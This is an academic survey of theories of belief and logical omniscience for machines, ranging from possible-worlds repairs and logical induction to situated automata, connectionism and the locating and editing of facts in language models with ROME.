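Parikh objects to explaining ignorance by computational difficulty. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, some sound system has it as an axiom and so proves it in one step. Difficulty, as computer scientists define it, applies to infinite families of questions, not to a single question. This counts against the claim that the conjecture is unknown because no fast algorithm could give the answer, but not against Halpern and his colleagues' definition, which depends on the algorithm an agent actually uses.

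### Belief in fragments

Lewis once held three beliefs about Princeton that could not all be true. He thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he explained this by saying that his beliefs were divided into fragments. Different fragments guided him on different occasions, and none contained all three beliefs. Stalnaker developed a similar view in *Inquiry* (1984).

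Formally, a believer has several sets of open worlds instead of one, and believes p if at least one set has p true in all of its worlds. Fagin and Halpern's paper also has a logic of this kind, in which an agent is a "society of minds" whose clusters of beliefs may contradict each other.

Suppose the robot uses L and "If L then K" when it plans to go out, and "If K then A" when it checks the house at night.

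| Fragment | Worlds open | Is A true in all of them? |
|---|---|---|
| Going out | w1, w2 | No, it is false in w2 |
| Night check | w1, w3, w4, w5, w7, w8 | No, it is false in w4 and w8 |
| Both combined | w1 | Yes |

The robot believes L, K and both conditionals, but not A. It comes to believe A when it combines the fragments, because w1 is the only world in both. On this view, each fragment is closed under logic, but reasoning is still useful because it combines information that the believer could previously use only separately.

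But every fragment still includes all logical truths and all the consequences of each belief in it. Someone who believes the conjunction of the rules of chess must believe it in some fragment, and in that fragment they also believe the correct answer to whether White can force a win. Fragments also can't explain why people have to work out that 97 is prime, since this is true in every possible world.

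Stalnaker handles such cases with his view that people lack information about language, here the information that the sentence "97 is prime" expresses a truth. *In Defence of Logical Omniscience*, a thesis from the University of Tartu, defends his combined view that deductive information is about language and deductive reasoning integrates dispositions to act. But facts about language have consequences too. If a person believes in one fragment that certain axioms are true and that certain rules preserve truth, that fragment also includes the truth of every theorem derivable from them. Splitting the axioms and rules among more fragments avoids this, but then it is unclear what determines the boundaries between fragments.

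Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo give a partial answer in *Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience*. They represent a state of mind by a family of credence functions, one for each condition in which a person might have to choose. When the person turns their attention to something, obvious logical facts about it become available to them. Deciding what to think about next is then a choice like any other, which one can assess by its expected usefulness. This lets Elga and Rayo require people to be competent at logic without requiring omniscience. But their account depends heavily on what counts as obvious, and what is obvious to a fast robot may not be obvious to a person.

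### Probabilities for sentences not yet proved

Credences raise the same problem. If credence is weight spread over possible worlds, everyone has a credence of 1 that 97 is prime, because 97 is prime in every possible world. Adding awareness to a model doesn't change this. Halpern and Pucella show that in their awareness models, logically equivalent sentences always have the same probability.

Impossible worlds allow a credence of one third, but they also remove nearly all the laws of probability. A sentence and its negation can both be true at one impossible world and both untrue at another, so their probabilities may add up to more than 1 or less than 1. Halpern and Pucella prove that the only remaining constraint on the probabilities is that each lies between 0 and 1.

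*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, restores some constraints on credences by looking at how they change over time. It describes a market in sentences. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, and its price on day n is the system's credence on that day. A separate process keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. A trader is a program that buys and sells shares based on the prices so far, and it must be efficient, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

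To value a trader's holdings on a given day, one considers every assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent with the list so far. The trader exploits the market if, over all days and all such assignments, its gains have no upper limit while its losses never exceed some fixed amount. The logical induction criterion is that

no efficient trader exploits the market.

Suppose the list contains the robot's three sentences from day 1, but the price of A stays at 60 cents forever. A trader could buy one share of A every day. Each share is worth a dollar in every assignment consistent with the list, so the trader gains 40 cents a day without risk. The criterion rules this out, so the price of A must approach one dollar.

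Garrabrant and colleagues prove several general results about any market that meets the criterion:

- The price of every sentence settles towards a limit, and the limits together obey the laws of probability. Provable sentences have a limit of 1.
- If an efficient program writes out one theorem per day, the price of each day's theorem on that day approaches 1 as the days go on. This holds even if the proofs are far too long to find in time.
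- If no efficient method can predict certain distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches one tenth for digits that the proof process has not yet reached.

They also give an algorithm that meets the criterion, though it is much too slow for practical use.

These guarantees hold only in the long run. The price of A could be 60 cents on the first day or for the first million days. Early prices can also be incoherent, like those of Parikh's imaginary gambler Carol, who gives X and Y probabilities of 0.3 each but gives "X or Y" 0.8. Someone could buy tickets on X and on Y from her for 60 cents in total, sell her a ticket on "X or Y" for 80 cents, and be at least 20 cents ahead whatever happened. A market that meets the criterion can start with such prices, but it cannot keep losing money this way forever.

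Logical induction also differs from the other repairs in its purpose. It sets a standard for credences in a system that is still computing, but it doesn't explain what gives a particular machine one credence and not another. Its credences are defined as market prices. A neural network has no such prices, so before applying the standard, one would have to decide which of the network's numbers or choices to count as credences.

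### What the repairs give up

Stalnaker meant his version of the possible-worlds account to define belief without relying on sentences in the head. The proposed repairs differ in how far they preserve that aim.

| Repair | What stays closed | Does the robot believe A? | Sentences or inner computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levesque's situations | Explicit belief under a weak logic without modus ponens; implicit belief under full logic | Implicitly; explicitly only if it leaves open no situation that fails to make A true | No stored sentences, but differences of wording can matter |
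| Awareness | Implicit belief under full logic; explicit belief under nothing in general | Implicitly; explicitly if A is on its list | A list of sentences, unless awareness depends only on concepts |
| Impossible worlds | Nothing, unless one restricts the worlds | Only if A is true in every world left open, impossible ones included | A list of sentences for each impossible world |
| Algorithmic knowledge | Implicit knowledge under full logic; explicit knowledge under whatever the algorithm guarantees | If the algorithm returns "Yes" | Both |
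| Fragmentation | Each fragment under full logic, but not the fragments together | If some fragment rules out every world where A is false | Neither, until one adds beliefs about language to explain mathematics |
| Logical induction | Certainty under full logic, but only in the limit | Its credence approaches 1, with no deadline | Both |

Halpern and Pucella compare awareness, impossible worlds and algorithmic knowledge with the simplest approach, a list of what the agent knows. If models are allowed in which the agent considers no world possible, all four approaches can represent any finite set of explicit beliefs. They therefore share no general laws of belief beyond ordinary propositional logic. Each definition can fit any finite set of observations of what a machine believes, so we cannot tell from such observations which one is right.

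Parikh objects that these repairs start with a logic that implies omniscience and adjust it, without first giving a criterion for measuring what someone believes. He measures belief by people's choices, including both the bets they accept and the sentences they agree to. By this criterion, the student who says that the ball costs 10 cents and would pay that much for it has a belief that conflicts with the student's other beliefs. Theorists can describe this conflict without listing impossible worlds.

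## What determines which worlds a machine leaves open

The house robot's stored sentences determine which worlds it leaves open. The possible-worlds account is attractive partly because it also covers machines without stored sentences, but in those machines something else has to rule worlds out. A Kripke model does not show what that is, because whoever builds the model chooses where to draw the arrows. Alechina and Logan object in *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents* that it is usually unclear what these arrows correspond to in a working program.

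### Correlation instead of storage

Rosenschein's *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (1985) contrasts two views of what it means for a machine to know something. On the usual view, the derivability account, a machine knows what is derivable from its stored sentences. On Rosenschein's alternative, the situated-automata approach, knowledge is a relation between the state of the machine and the state of its environment. Engineers use logic to describe this relation, but the machine need not use any.

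He developed the idea with Leslie Pack Kaelbling. Their definition is that

a machine in state s knows p if and only if p is true in every environment state that can occur together with s.

Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, give a more detailed version. A machine has locations, such as memory registers, and each location has a value at each time. A world w is a complete history, in which w(a, t) is the value of location a at time t. The designer picks out a set W of worlds that are consistent with the laws of nature and any other constraints. Propositions are sets of pairs, each consisting of a world and a time. The information in location a when it has the value v is the set

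Mₐ(v) = {(w, t) : w is in W and w(a, t) = v},

and the location carries the information that p if p is true at every pair in this set.

The values need not look like sentences. In one example, a location contains two numbers that describe the age of a man called Fred. [1, 14] means that Fred is at least 14, while a pair that starts with 0 carries no information. The designer can add the fact that 18-year-olds can vote. A compiler can then work out, before the machine runs, that a "Fred can vote" location should be on whenever the first number is 1 and the second is at least 18, so the running machine only compares numbers.

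The survey page *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* quotes a similar example about the weather. The designer specifies that whenever bit 1 is on, it is raining, that rain makes the ground wet, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The designer also specifies that an output bit should be on only when the ground is wet. The compiler turns this into a small circuit. At each clock tick, such a circuit moves to a value that represents what must be true one tick later, given its input and its previous value. Rosenschein and Kaelbling prove by induction on time that if the inputs always mean something true, so do the internal values.

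So some derivation does take place, but the compiler does it in advance. According to *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents*, this approach shows that symbolic representations are often inefficient and hard to keep correct, though they are still the better choice in some machines.

### A one-bit light sensor

Suppose a light sensor in a house has a single bit, which is 1 only when it is day and the curtains are open.

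| Time | Curtains | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Open | 1 |
| Day | Closed | 0 |
| Night | Open | 0 |
| Night | Closed | 0 |

A reading of 1 can occur in only one of the four environment states, the one in which it is day and the curtains are open, so it carries the information that both are true. A reading of 0 can occur in any of the other three states, so it carries only the information that it is night or the curtains are closed. It does not carry the information that it is night, because it is day in one of those three states.

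Locations can carry more information together than separately. Suppose a switch on the curtain rail reads 1 when the curtains are open and 0 when they are closed. On its own, the switch carries no information about the time of day. But if the light sensor reads 0 and the switch reads 1, the only state compatible with both readings is night with open curtains, so the pair carries the information that it is night. In general, the information in a pair of values is the intersection of the two sets:

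M₍ₐ,ᵦ₎(u, v) = Mₐ(u) ∩ Mᵦ(v).

The sensor is also logically omniscient. When it reads 1, it knows every logical consequence of the fact that it is day and the curtains are open, although it has one bit of memory and does no reasoning. Seel (1991), in *The 'Logical Omniscience' of Reactive Systems*, observes that we can formally describe what such fast, simple mechanisms know even if they manipulate no formulas, but that the problem of omniscience then returns in a new form.

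### Local states

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, apply the same idea to systems with several parts, such as a group of robots or a computer network. A global state consists of the state of the environment and a local state for each part, or "process". A run is one complete way the system could evolve over time, and the system is a set of runs. A process knows p in a global state if p is true in every global state of the system where that process has the same local state. They later developed this approach with Yoram Moses in the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995).

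Here the machine does determine the arrows of the Kripke model. An arrow leads from one global state to another exactly when the machine has the same local state in both. For the light sensor, each global state has arrows to itself and to every other state with the same reading, 0 or 1.

The resulting logic, called S5, has the counterparts of principles 4 and 5 for knowledge, because a machine leaves the same states open in all the states it cannot tell apart. When the sensor reads 0, it therefore knows that it does not know that it is night. Knowing something here requires only that it be true whenever the reading is 0, so the sensor does not have to examine itself. Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge "external". A designer can use it to reason about a process, but the process cannot use it to answer questions.

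Since every state has an arrow to itself, S5 also includes the principle that whatever a machine knows is true.

### The lamp at night

If someone shines a desk lamp on the sensor at night and it reads 1, the sensor cannot be wrong about the time of day under this definition, although most people would probably say it is.

If the designer included the lamp among the possible states of the environment, the table needs another row, in which it is night and the reading is 1. A reading of 1 then carries only the information that either it is day with the curtains open or someone is shining a lamp on the sensor. It doesn't carry the information that it is day, even at noon when the lamp is in a cupboard.

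If the designer left out the lamp, the value 1 does carry the information that it is day, because the definition covers only worlds in W, and the sensor is right in all of them. But the actual situation is then one that the designer assumed could not occur.

So this defines knowledge. A definition of belief has to let the set of open worlds exclude the actual world, and there are at least three ways to do that.

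### What a state indicates in normal conditions

One can define a machine's beliefs by what its states correlate with in normal conditions, and then attribute the same beliefs to those states in abnormal conditions. If the sensor normally operates without a lamp shining on it, state 1 means that it is day. When a lamp puts the sensor in state 1 at night, the sensor falsely believes that it is day.

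Dretske proposed something like this in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). During a learning period, a teacher or the environment ensures that an internal state occurs only when some fact obtains, and the state comes to mean that fact. Afterwards, the state can also occur when the fact does not obtain. In Stalnaker's *Inquiry*, a believer that p is in a state that it would be in, under optimal conditions, only if p were true. Chalmers treats such proposals as versions of an information principle, on which a state represents what it correlates with under relevant conditions, such as those of evolution or training.

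Let N be the set of normal worlds. Under this definition, a machine believes p if p is true in every world in N where it has its present local state. Since its local state is the same in all of those worlds, it leaves the same worlds open in each, which gives principles 4 and 5. If each of its local states occurs somewhere in N, its beliefs are consistent and obey KD45. Its beliefs can still be false because the actual world need not be in N.

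But some local states may never occur in normal conditions. Suppose someone shines the lamp on the light sensor at night with the curtains closed. The sensor reads 1, which normally happens only when the curtains are open, while the curtain switch reads 0. No normal world contains this pair of readings, so the machine leaves no world open and counts as believing every proposition. One could treat the sensor and the switch as separate fragments, as Lewis did with his beliefs about Princeton. The machine would then have two contradictory beliefs about the curtains without believing everything else. The problem is worse for a neural network, because its exact activations for a new sentence have probably never occurred before. To apply the definition to a network, one would need to choose features of its activations that recur across many inputs.

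In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor raised a different objection to Dretske's learning period. If someone had shone the lamp on the sensor during that period, it would have read 1. So the sensor was already disposed to read 1 when it was day *or* the lamp was on, and it was just luck that no one had used the lamp. It isn't obvious why this accident should determine what the reading means. Saying that the sensor's job is to detect daylight would help, but then what it believes depends on its purpose as well as on correlation.

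### Ranking worlds by plausibility

A machine could also leave the lamp open as a possibility but treat it as unlikely. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I*, define belief this way:

an agent believes p if and only if it knows that p is more plausible than not-p.

In their definition, a plausibility measure assigns a value to each set of worlds, and the only constraint on comparisons is that a set must be at least as plausible as any of its subsets. Some values may not be comparable. Probability is one plausibility measure. Another is a ranking by degree of surprise, in which a set of worlds is as surprising as its least surprising member.

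Suppose that worlds where someone shines a lamp on the sensor have a surprise of 1, and all others have a surprise of 0. When the sensor reads 1, it leaves open one world where it is day and another where it is night and the lamp is on. The day world is more plausible because it has the lower surprise, so the sensor believes that it is day. The sensor knows only that it is day or the lamp is on, which is still true if it is night and the belief is false.

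The definition includes knowledge because an agent may be unsure which plausibility measure is right. In Friedman and Halpern's example, Alice does not know that it typically doesn't rain in San Francisco in the summer. She leaves open worlds with different plausibility measures, and she believes a statement only if it is more plausible than its negation under every one of those measures.

If the measure is a probability, the lottery paradox can return. Friedman and Halpern show that beliefs are closed under conjunction if the measure meets the following condition for any sets A, B and C with no worlds in common:

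if A ∪ B is more plausible than C, and A ∪ C is more plausible than B, then A is more plausible than B ∪ C.

A lottery with three tickets, each equally likely to win, violates this condition. Any two tickets together are more likely to include the winner than the third, but no ticket is more likely to win than the other two combined. Rankings by surprise satisfy the condition. With two further natural assumptions about how knowledge and plausibility are related, belief again obeys KD45.

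When the plausibility measure covers whole runs, the agent can also correct its mistakes. It discards the runs that new information rules out and keeps the relative plausibility of the rest. If the sensor's owner adds a wire that detects current in the lamp, the machine can discard the runs where the lamp is off and conclude that it is night. With such a ranking, the house robot would have had less plausible worlds left to consider when it saw that the door was unlocked after all.

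Rosenschein and Michal Irani tried a version of situated automata with probabilities, and found that it made machines harder to build from separate parts. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it is day with open curtains, and a 1% chance that it is night with the lamp shining on the sensor. If the sensor reads 1, the probability of day is 0.40 ÷ 0.41, or about 98%. But if another part of the machine detects current in the lamp, and people use the lamp only at night, the probability of day given both readings is zero. So the designer can no longer work out what each part indicates separately and then combine the results. To address this, Rosenschein and Irani had the designer state bounds on the probabilities, given partial information about the machine's state.

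### Worlds in which the machine's actions make sense

Stalnaker and Lewis also looked at what a believer does. In *Inquiry*, Stalnaker proposed that to believe p is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if p and one's other beliefs were true. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis asked how one could work out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl, and what his words mean, given all the physical facts about him.

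Suppose the owner connects the light sensor to the door of a henhouse. The door opens when the reading is 1 and shuts when it is 0. The owner wants the hens to be out by day and safe from foxes at night. Opening the door serves this purpose in worlds where it is day, so on this account a reading of 1 amounts to a belief that it is day. When the desk lamp makes the door open at night, that belief is false.

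A reading of 0 now amounts to a belief that it is night, because the worlds where it is night are the ones where shutting the hens in makes sense. But 0 does not carry the information that it is night. If the owner leaves the curtains closed all day, the door stays shut, and on this account the machine has a false belief about the time. On the account based on correlation in normal conditions, it has no such false belief, because closed curtains are normal.

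However, the same behaviour also fits other combinations of belief and desire. The machine would behave identically if it wanted foxes to eat the hens and took 1 to mean night. Behaviour alone cannot rule out this interpretation, because any strange belief can be paired with a desire that makes the resulting actions sensible.

Stalnaker's solution was to combine action with correlation. Under good conditions 1 occurs by day, so it is a poor candidate for a belief that it is night. Lewis required an interpreter to ascribe to Karl, as far as possible, the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given his history. An engineer can simply look up the machine's goal in its specification. Rosenschein and Kaelbling even define other goals in terms of information. If the machine's overall goal is N, having a further goal P means having the information that P implies N. But this works only if somebody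 has specified N.

### Windowsills and cameras

A windowsill that is warm only when the sun shines on it also carries the information that it is day. If correlation were enough for knowledge, the windowsill would know that it is day, and most household objects would have similar knowledge about the weather.

Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, looks for a definition of knowledge at the level of physics, partly so that people could detect when a trained AI system knows more than they expected. He asks what distinguishes an object inscribed with instructions for building advanced technology from an ordinary rock, or from a video camera that has travelled through space recording data since the universe began. One candidate is mutual information, which measures how much less uncertain we become about one thing when we learn the state of another. If the four states in the sensor's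 table are equally likely, the mutual information between the sensor and the time of day is about 0.31 bits, where 1 bit would be enough to determine the time of day. A camera pointed at the sky could provide that full bit, along with information about many other things. Flint concludes that mutual information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

Considering only normal conditions does not exclude the windowsill or the camera, because both are reliable under those conditions. A plausibility ranking does not exclude the windowsill either, since we could supply one for it as easily as for a sensor. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske added that a state must control what the system does, and must do so *because* of what it indicates. This excludes the windowsill, because its warmth does not control anything.

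An account based on action handles these cases best, because neither the windowsill nor the camera uses its information to pursue a goal. But Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, is not satisfied with this kind of account either. One objection is that some knowledge never influences any action. If a robot maps a warehouse and its battery then fails for good, it still seems to have known where the shelves were. Stalnaker can reply that his account concerns dispositions. Unlike the camera, the robot was disposed to use its information, because it would have used the map if someone had sent it to fetch a box before its battery failed.

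Chalmers notes that researchers who train probes on neural networks face the same objection, that correlations are easy to find. They often respond by changing the activations to see whether the network's output changes accordingly, which also tests whether the network uses what the probe detects.

### Who chooses the possible runs?

The designer's choice to include the lamp in W or leave it out determined whether 1 carried the information that it was day. Extreme choices of W have stranger results. If W contains every physically possible history, there is nearly always some way to fool a sensor, so machines know almost nothing about their surroundings. If W contains only the actual history and the machine has a clock that never shows the same time twice, each local state occurs just once. Everything true at that moment is then true whenever the machine is in that state, so the machine knows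 everything.

Fagin and colleagues give a subtler example with two robots. Suppose Alice does not know whether p is true, but she does know that one of two things is the case:

- p is true and Bob knows that it is true; or
- p is false and Bob does not know that it is false.

This is consistent with S5, but there is an argument that it can never happen. If p were false, Bob could tell Alice that he doesn't know p, and she could work out that p is false. But two robots cannot discover a fact about their environment just by talking if neither had any information about it. So p must be true. The same reasoning applies in every state where Alice has the same information, so Alice knows p, which contradicts the original assumption.

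Now let p be "the communication line between Alice and Bob is working". Alice sends Bob a message and he receives it, so Bob knows that the line works. Alice doesn't, because she doesn't know whether her message arrived. She does know that if the line works, Bob knows it, and that if it doesn't, Bob can't tell a broken line from her silence. The argument that excluded this combination relied on the assumption that Bob could always send a message, which he can't do over a broken line. What Alice can know therefore depends on how the facts in question affect the possible runs.

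When worlds are ranked by plausibility, the choice of ranking also affects what an agent believes. Friedman and Halpern consider an electronic circuit with five components that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output 2, but it outputs 1. Three explanations include no unnecessary faults. One particular component may have failed alone, or a second component may have failed together with either of two others. If worlds with fewer faults are always more plausible, an agent testing the circuit believes that only the first component has failed. If one set of faults is more plausible than another only when the second set contains all the faults in the first and at least one more, the three explanations are not comparable, and an agent with the same observations believes that one of them is correct without believing which.

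The machine also needs a ranking over complete runs. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* points out that even a system with only two possible states has uncountably many runs, so it is not obvious how an agent could describe such a ranking. Simplifying assumptions about independence help. But Friedman and Halpern treat plausibility as the agent's own estimate, so a definition of machine belief must still identify something in the machine that does the ranking. The one-bit sensor contains nothing that ranks runs, and only its owner thinks that lamps are unlikely.

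Referring to normal or training conditions makes the choice less arbitrary, at least when there is a record of the machine's training or testing. An account based on action also makes the answer depend more on the machine itself, because its dispositions do not depend on our model of it. But the theorist still has to decide which conditions were normal or, on the action-based account, which goals to ascribe to the machine.

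This may not matter much for engineering. A designer who wants to show that a door will never close on someone's hand can state the assumptions, choose W to fit them and prove the result. It matters more if we want to know what a machine believes regardless of why we are describing it.

### Information the program cannot use

Suppose a computer stores a scrambled version of its owner's password, and only one password could have produced it. The password is the same in every world where the computer is in this state, so by the possible-worlds definition the computer knows the password, even though scrambling is meant to make the password infeasible to recover.

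Alechina and Logan give an example that involves no hard calculation. Suppose that a program's present local state occurs in just one global state of the system, and only one global state can follow it. By the possible-worlds definition, the program already knows everything that will be true at the next moment, including facts about parts of the system it has no contact with. They reasonably deny that a program must know its future just because the system is deterministic.

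Rosenschein and Kaelbling regard the same feature as an advantage. Infinitely many sentences may follow from the information in a single value, but the machine does not have to represent them separately, so a simple circuit can track complicated conditions. This is a good reason to use the definition when designing a machine, but a weaker reason to describe all those sentences as the machine's beliefs, since the circuit may act on only a few of them.

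Normal conditions and plausibility rankings do not solve this problem, because both still define belief as truth throughout a set of worlds. Basing belief on action helps somewhat, since a computer that cannot recover the password will not act as if it knew the password. But a set of worlds that makes one action sensible is still one where all the logical consequences of the machine's beliefs are true, including those that would matter for other actions.

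Alechina and Logan instead look only at the machine's memory. Following Rosenschein and Kaelbling, they describe the memory as a set of locations with values, but translate particular values directly into sentences. If the location for a temperature sensor contains 20, the machine believes that it is 20 °C outside. One could also translate all values above 20 into the single belief that it is warm. If the sensor fails and the location is empty, the machine may have no belief about the temperature. If two sensors disagree, it can believe both a sentence and its negation. The translation does not depend on whether the sentences are true, so false beliefs need no special treatment.

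The machine then believes only what the translation assigns to it, not the logical consequences of those beliefs. Alechina and Logan would add a consequence only if the program can derive it quickly relative to the model's timescale. For example, if we check on a machine every ten minutes, we can credit it with believing whatever its program derives in that time.

Such beliefs are also useful for proving that programs work. In one example, a vacuum-cleaning robot has goals to clean two rooms and chooses its actions by checking its beliefs about which room it is in and whether its battery is charged. It has to recharge after cleaning a room. An automated theorem prover showed that if the robot starts in the first room with a charged battery, it can clean both rooms in three passes through its program. Every belief in the proof corresponds to an entry that the program checks.

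This approach gives up the original aim of defining belief without sentences, although the sentences are now in the theorist's translation and need not be in the machine. It also does not explain why a given translation is correct. If a memory location stores a temperature sensor's reading, the number 20 there could mean that it is 20 °C outside, or only that a wire has a certain voltage. The natural reason to choose the first meaning is that the number normally matches the outdoor temperature. If the owner accidentally leaves the sensor in the freezer, the machine's belief that it is −18 °C outside is false only because the number is supposed to match the outdoor temperature.

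## Whether distributed weights store individual beliefs

Alechina and Logan could translate a vacuum-cleaning robot's memory into sentences because each memory location held one item, such as the room the robot was in. The weights of a neural network don't divide into separate items like this, because each weight affects the network's answers to many different inputs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like such a network, people have no beliefs.

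### Beliefs that come and go one at a time

Ramsey and colleagues treat our everyday explanations of what people do as a theory, and beliefs as things the theory postulates. On this theory, a person can gain or lose one belief while the rest stay the same. Their example is Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

One belief can also be active while another is idle. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. We normally assume that there is a fact about which beliefs he used.

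The argument then goes as follows:

1. Everyday psychology is committed to separable beliefs. Each has a content, and each can cause other beliefs and actions on its own.
2. In some neural networks, many weights together carry the information about any one proposition, and each weight carries information about many propositions. No part of the network represents a single proposition.
3. Nothing in such a network can therefore contribute to one inference and stay idle in another, as Clouseau's belief about the train can. So the network contains nothing that we could identify with beliefs.
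4. If the best theory of human memory describes a network of this kind, there are no beliefs.

The last step needs more than evidence that an old theory was wrong. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were wrong about the planets, but the planets do exist. Chemists, however, concluded that there was no phlogiston, the substance they had thought burning things release. Ramsey and colleagues say the difference is whether the new theory contains anything similar enough to what the old one postulated to be identified with it, and they admit that this is a judgement call. They also leave open whether human memory is such a network. The argument applies only if the network is a theory of psychology, and not if it merely describes the hardware of a mind that has ordinary beliefs.

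### Sixteen propositions in 73 numbers

To illustrate the second premise, Ramsey and colleagues built Network A, which has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It classifies sentences such as "Dogs have fur" as true or false. Eight inputs code for the animal and eight for what it has, so "dogs" is 11000011 and "fur" is 00001111. They trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified two sentences outside the training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

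If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights. Each of the five hidden and output units also has a bias, a fixed number that it adds to its input. The network uses these same 73 numbers for all sixteen sentences. In a semantic network, an older kind of memory model, each proposition has its own node, and a programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the rest. Ramsey and colleagues find no separate part for each proposition in Network A. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition contributed to an answer.

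They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and in their view none of these differences corresponded to the added sentence. They conclude that networks with the information that dogs have fur may have nothing in common describable in terms of units and weights. In everyday psychology, by contrast, we treat people who believe that dogs have fur as a group we can generalise about.

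This comparison is weaker than it seems because Ramsey and colleagues don't measure how similar the two networks are, and lists of weights can exaggerate the differences. For example, Network A's four hidden units can be listed in any of 24 orders. If their connections move with them, reordering the units changes the list of weights but not what the network computes.

Their coding also gives the added sentence some weights of its own. "Eggs" is coded as 11001000, and no other predicate switches on either of the first two units in that group. Each of these two units has four connections, so eight weights in Network B affect only its answers about eggs. Setting them to zero would leave the other sixteen answers unchanged. These weights would also affect the answer to "Dogs have eggs", and a different coding would get rid of them, so they aren't a stored belief that fish have eggs. But they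 show that the claim of "no identifiable part" rested partly on how the weights looked.

### Causes without separate parts

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects to the inference that a belief cannot be a separate cause if it is not a separate part of the network. A gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, although the complicated chemical structure that makes up the gene may have no special significance in biochemistry. Similarly, a pattern across many weights might cause an answer even if the theory of networks has no term for that pattern. To rule this out, Ramsey and colleagues would have to show that distributed patterns have no effects, which they do not attempt. Egan also doubts that beliefs are quite as separable as Ramsey and colleagues claim. For example, if Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that nobody can reach him by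 phone.

Others reply that the separate states are in the activations. For "Dogs have fur", the four hidden units of Network A take the values (21, 75, 73, 12), and other sentences produce other values. One could treat each set of values as a point in a four-dimensional space and identify the belief with that point. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last, whereas a network has only one activation pattern at a time. A lasting belief might be the network's disposition to produce the pattern. But they say all these dispositions depend on the same weights, so we can't make sense of one being causally active while another is not.

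Egan sees no reason to demand one account of both kinds of belief. The weights and the network's learning history can explain its lasting beliefs, and activations can explain its current ones, a division Chalmers also suggests. This answers the objection about time but not yet the Clouseau example, because Network A never infers one proposition from another. It goes from a sentence to a verdict in one step through four hidden units, so it has no premises that could be active or idle.

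Researchers can test this question experimentally in a language model, because the model has many layers and can write out intermediate conclusions. If they could identify the activations that carry "the hotel is closed" and those that carry "the train is out of service", they could alter each set separately, and then both together, to find out which ones the model's conclusion about the butler depended on.

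In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) offered a small network as a counterexample to the whole argument. According to Egan, one can add or delete a single representation in this network even though each representation is distributed. But the features of the network that act separately may not be the distributed ones.

### Changing one fact in shared weights

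Suppose a network with two inputs and one output stores whether each of a house's two doors is locked. The input (1, 1) stands for the front door and (1, −1) for the back door, and a positive output means "locked". With the weights 3 and 1, the output is 3 + 1 = 4 for the front door and 3 − 1 = 2 for the back door, so both count as locked. Each output depends on both weights, so neither weight stores the state of one door in particular.

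If the weights change to 1 and 3, the output for the front door is still 4, but the output for the back door becomes 1 − 3 = −2, or "unlocked". Both weights have changed, but only the answer for the back door is different. This works because the two inputs are at right angles, so the change in the weights, (−2, 2), adds −2 + 2 = 0 to the output for the front door. No third input could be at right angles to both, so if the network also had to store a fact about a third door, changing one fact would usually disturb another. Larger layers allow more inputs to be at right angles to one another, but they also have more facts to store.

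Researchers have used the same idea to edit language models, with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) gives the example of the prompt "Emmanuel Macron is the President of". ROME treats a table of weights W in one layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the layer's input for the subject, here Macron, and the corresponding value leads the model to answer "France". To get "England" instead, one works out a new value v and adds a table Δ to the weights such that

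(W + Δ)k ≈ v.

Δ has rank one, so it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. Its effect on any other input depends on how closely that input lines up with the row. ROME can therefore change many weights and still have little effect on most other facts.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

To choose a layer, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method called causal tracing. Chalmers describes how it works for one fact:

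1. Give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record its activations. It answers "Paris".
2. Corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answers "Paris".
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but restore the original activations in one place, and see how far this brings "Paris" back.

Repeating the third step for each place shows which activations matter most. The last token in the last layer matters a great deal, as one would expect, because the model's answer comes from there. The next most important activations are in the middle layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports a similar result for a toy model with two layers, where scores were higher for the first layer than for the second.

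Meng and colleagues then checked whether editing worked at the locations tracing had identified. They tested ROME on 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and on 2,000 facts in GPT-J, which has 6 billion. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, and carried over best to other wordings at layer 18. Training GPT-J further on the new fact, without ROME, always produced the new answer but made nearly 90% of the answers to neighbouring prompts wrong.

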